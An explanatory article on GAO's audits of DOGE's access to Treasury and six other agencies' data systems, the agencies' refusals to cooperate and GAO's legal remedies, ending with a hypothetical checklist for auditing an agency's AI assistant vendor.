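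GAO still counted it as a control failure, and was right to, because the bureau was lucky with the timing. If employee B had received the login details on January 31, the employee could have used the account to change payment amounts.

### The six recommendations

GAO made six recommendations. The bureau agreed with three and took no clear position on the other three.

| Recommendation | The bureau's response |
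|---|---|
| Define the background screening people need before they get broad access | No clear position; said the Treasury's security manual already does this |
| Require security and privacy training before broad access | Agreed |
| Check that people have signed the IT rules first | No clear position; said the Treasury now has a process for its own staff |
| Check that permissions match what managers approved | Agreed |
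| Hold exit interviews and get signatures even when people leave suddenly, starting with employee B | No clear position; said its exit procedures don't cover Treasury employees |
| Block unencrypted payment information in outgoing emails, or review such emails to other agencies | Agreed |

Several of these problems arose because employee B worked for the Treasury but used the bureau's systems. The bureau thought the exit interview was the Treasury's job, and the Treasury agreed but didn't hold one. Bureau security staff assumed that anyone with a bureau laptop had already signed the rules.

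The training deadline was also too late. Employee B was at the Treasury for 17 days, and bureau officials said the employee had not needed to finish the training because new computer users have 60 days to complete it.

Treasury lawyers raised the bureau's best objection, that it would be infeasible to review every email that sends unencrypted payment information to another agency. This may be true if people have to read the emails, but GAO's recommendation allows the bureau to block them automatically instead. Automatic blocking could delay legitimate payments if the tool raises many false alarms, so the bureau would need to test the new setting before relying on it.

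The bureau had implemented none of the recommendations as of September 2026, five months after the report, according to GAO's *DOGE* (2026). GAO is preparing a second report that will cover DOGE's access at the rest of the Treasury and later dates.

### What GAO could learn at the other six agencies

The second audit ran from March 2025 to September 2026. It covered the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Education Department, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Small Business Administration (SBA) and Veterans Affairs (VA).

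The first four agencies reported that their DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems in total. These systems managed contracts, grants, staff records and finances, and contained personal information. But the agencies did not give GAO enough information to determine what the teams could do in them, such as whether they could view personal details or change data. SBA and VA did not respond to questions about which systems their teams could use.

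The table combines details from the summary page for GAO's *DOGE* and from FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026).

| Agency | Information on access | Evidence on controls |
|---|---|---|
| CFPB | Reported levels of access to eight systems | Six team members had a privacy briefing and four completed security training |
| Education | Two of six team members had access, level not given | Five of six signed the IT rules |
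| SEC | Partial | One background check under way; another from 2017, outcome not confirmed |
| NOAA | Partial | None |
| SBA | None | None |
| VA | None | None |

Even the better answers had obvious gaps. Education did not respond to repeated requests for the sixth signature, so GAO couldn't tell whether that person had refused to sign, never received the form, or signed a copy that the department didn't send. The department also disputed a report that a team member could see personal information in one system, but did not answer questions that might have resolved this.

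VA did not respond to GAO, even though its own inspector general was able to read internal messages and meeting minutes when reviewing the department's chatbots. This suggests that an agency can cooperate with its inspector general and still refuse GAO.

### The agencies' reasons and GAO's answer

FedScoop reported that CFPB, Education and the SEC withheld some answers, citing pending lawsuits or "the nature of the information." CFPB also complained that the requests were an undue burden and showed a "fundamental lack of understanding" of how the government manages its executives. NOAA's general counsel argued that GAO lacked authority to audit it at the request of a ranking member, the senior minority-party member of a congressional committee.

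NOAA was probably not alone in disputing GAO's authority. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that two agencies did so. *Six Agencies Let DOGE Into the Building* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) identifies the other as the SEC, which reportedly believed that only a committee or its chair may request an audit. The same article says VA confirmed in June 2026 that it would neither answer GAO nor explain why. The article is satirical commentary, so its details need more caution than GAO's findings.

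GAO replied that it has "ample statutory authority" to do the work and get the information. The main provisions are sections 716 and 717 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code. Section 716 authorizes the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, to obtain the agency records GAO needs for its work. It also requires each agency to give the Comptroller General information about its duties, activities and organization.

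NOAA's argument has some basis in section 717, which lists three ways for an evaluation to begin: on the Comptroller General's own initiative, by order of either house of Congress, or at the request of a committee with jurisdiction. A request from a ranking member is not among them. But if the Comptroller General can start an evaluation without any request, a suggestion from a ranking member should not make it unlawful. Section 716 does not make access to records depend on who proposed the audit. Members of Congress, including six ranking members, also asked for the Treasury audit, and the Treasury gave GAO access to its logs.

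The objection about sensitive information is even weaker. Section 716 requires GAO to keep a record as confidential as the agency's head must, and GAO staff face the same penalties as agency staff for leaking it. GAO pointed out that it had routinely obtained such information in earlier cybersecurity audits, including from some of the same agencies.

Pending lawsuits are a better reason for caution, because a document prepared for a court case could help the other side if it leaked. But the legal exceptions for this are narrow and do not cover everything related to a lawsuit. A training certificate or a list of account permissions would rarely reveal an agency's legal strategy.

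### What GAO can do about a refusal

GAO cannot fine an agency or seize its files, but the U.S. Code gives it a way to get a court order:

1. GAO sends the agency's head a written request that states its authority and its reason for wanting the record. The head has 20 days to respond, and must describe anything withheld and explain why.
2. If GAO still can't inspect the record, it may report the refusal to the President, the OMB director, the Attorney General, the agency's head and Congress.
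3. After another 20 days, GAO may sue the agency's head in the federal district court in Washington.
4. If the court orders the agency to produce the record and its head disobeys, the court may punish that as contempt.

GAO could therefore sue about six weeks after a formal request. In 2017 Congress strengthened GAO's position by directing courts to recognize its authority to sue for records.

GAO can't sue for records of activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or for records that another law specifically exempts from disclosure to GAO. The President or the OMB director can also block a lawsuit by certifying that disclosure could substantially impair the government's operations, but only for certain records that agencies may withhold from the public, such as privileged internal documents and law-enforcement files. The certification must include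 a full explanation, and neither official can delegate it.

That gives the OMB director, Russell Vought, considerable influence over GAO's access. Vought has questioned whether GAO should exist, according to a Washington Post story that the Daily Herald carried in May 2026.

GAO does not appear to have sued any of the six agencies. A lawsuit would take time and money, could end in a ruling that weakens GAO's powers, and might make other agencies less cooperative. But if GAO never sues, agencies have little reason to answer questions they would rather avoid. GAO had the same trouble in another review that summer, when the Executive Office of the President did not respond to requests for DOGE staff's training records and financial disclosures. FedScoop's *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database* (December 4, 2026) reported that CFPB had left more of GAO's questions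 unanswered, about its consumer complaint system. CFPB's general counsel called the matter a "non-existent issue".

However, agencies can't stop GAO from publishing what it has. A neighbouring provision of Title 31 of the U.S. Code bars GAO from delaying a report because an agency hasn't commented within the time allowed.

Congress could also remove one of the agencies' arguments by having a committee with jurisdiction request the audit, such as the homeland security committee that Senator Hassan expects to lead. NOAA could then no longer object that the request came from a ranking member.

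Private lawsuits are another way to get facts. In October 2026 Judge Denise Cote ruled that the Office of Personnel Management had illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE (FedScoop, *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules*, 2026). She found no credible explanation for why DOGE needed personal information to modernize the agency. A court can force the government to give evidence, but its job is to decide whether someone broke the law, so it does not usually check every account and setting, as an auditor would.

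### Controls that failed, controls that worked and missing evidence

The two audits support three different conclusions, which are easily confused in a headline about DOGE and data security. The Treasury audit contains an example of each.

| Conclusion | Example from the Treasury | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The control failed | The email tool let an unencrypted payment file through | Repair the control and test it again |
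| The control worked | Employee B connected a USB device, and the laptop blocked access to it | Keep the control and retest it after changes |
| Nobody can tell | No log links employee A to the data that staff showed on their screens | Create the missing record, or end that kind of access |

At the six agencies, GAO mostly reached the third conclusion, finding neither that DOGE staff had stolen or altered anything nor that the agencies had protected their data. GAO reported "no evidence of changes" at the Treasury because its auditors read the logs and found none, but it had no such logs to read at VA.

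GAO's rating scale could cause confusion. In the Treasury audit, GAO rated a control "not implemented" if the bureau provided no evidence of it. This was fair because the bureau was cooperating and would normally have produced a signed form if it had one. Under the same rule, VA would have failed every test, even if its controls were excellent.

A refusal might still be weak evidence of a problem. Suppose half of all agencies have serious failures, and that 60% of those agencies refuse an audit, compared with 40% of the rest. The chance that an agency that refuses has serious failures is then:

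(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 60%

The refusal raises the chance from 50% to 60%, which is weak evidence but a reason to keep asking. The true increase could be smaller, because some agencies objected to who had requested the audit and might have refused even if their records were perfect.

At the National Labor Relations Board, GAO reviewed request forms, approvals and sign-in logs, and found no evidence that DOGE staff had used the board's systems between April 16 and July 25, 2025. It left out earlier dates to avoid overlapping with an investigation by the board's inspector general into a whistleblower's claim of improper access. The result is good evidence for the period GAO reviewed, but it doesn't resolve the whistleblower's claim.

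### The same test applied to an AI project

An auditor could test an AI project much as GAO tested the Treasury. The following list is an illustration, not GAO's procedure. In this hypothetical case, the benefits office has hired a vendor to run its AI assistant for a year.

1. **Who may query the data?** Compare the approved list of users with the accounts that actually work, then log in as an ordinary clerk and try to open a restricted file. If the assistant fetches every file through one shared account, the logs may not show which clerk asked, and the auditor will have the same problem as with employee A.
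2. **What leaves the agency?** List every place the assistant sends data, including the vendor's servers, search engines and email. Then plant an invented payment file and ask the assistant to send it out. A tool that checks only email would miss a file that leaves through a web connection.
3. **Does the vendor keep the data or train on it?** Read the contract, check the settings and ask for the vendor's storage and training records. A ban in the contract is a rule, and the auditor still needs evidence that the vendor follows it.
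4. **What do the logs record?** Pick ten of the assistant's answers and try to trace each one to a user, a prompt, the files it drew on and the version of the model.
5. **What does the vendor delete at the end?** Ask for a deletion record that includes backups, and check that the old accounts no longer work. If the vendor trained a model on the files, deleting them won't remove what the model learned.

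For each question, the auditor should record whether the control worked, failed or could not be tested. Using invented files also reduces the risk of exposing real claimants' information during the audit. In its privacy review, GAO found no adequate OMB guidance on this problem.

The third and fifth questions will probably be the hardest, because the vendor has most of the evidence. The auditor can see that the office has switched off training in its settings, but the vendor controls the servers where the data goes. In a separate audit of cloud contracts, GAO warned that agencies may be slow to detect attempts at unauthorized access.

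The office should therefore agree on auditors' access with the vendor before it signs the contract. GAO can subpoena a company's records, but only those to which a law or the company's agreement already gives it access. A clause that gives GAO and the inspector general the vendor's logs, storage records and proof of deletion would be easy to add before signing. A year later, when the project has ended, the vendor would have much less reason to agree to it.
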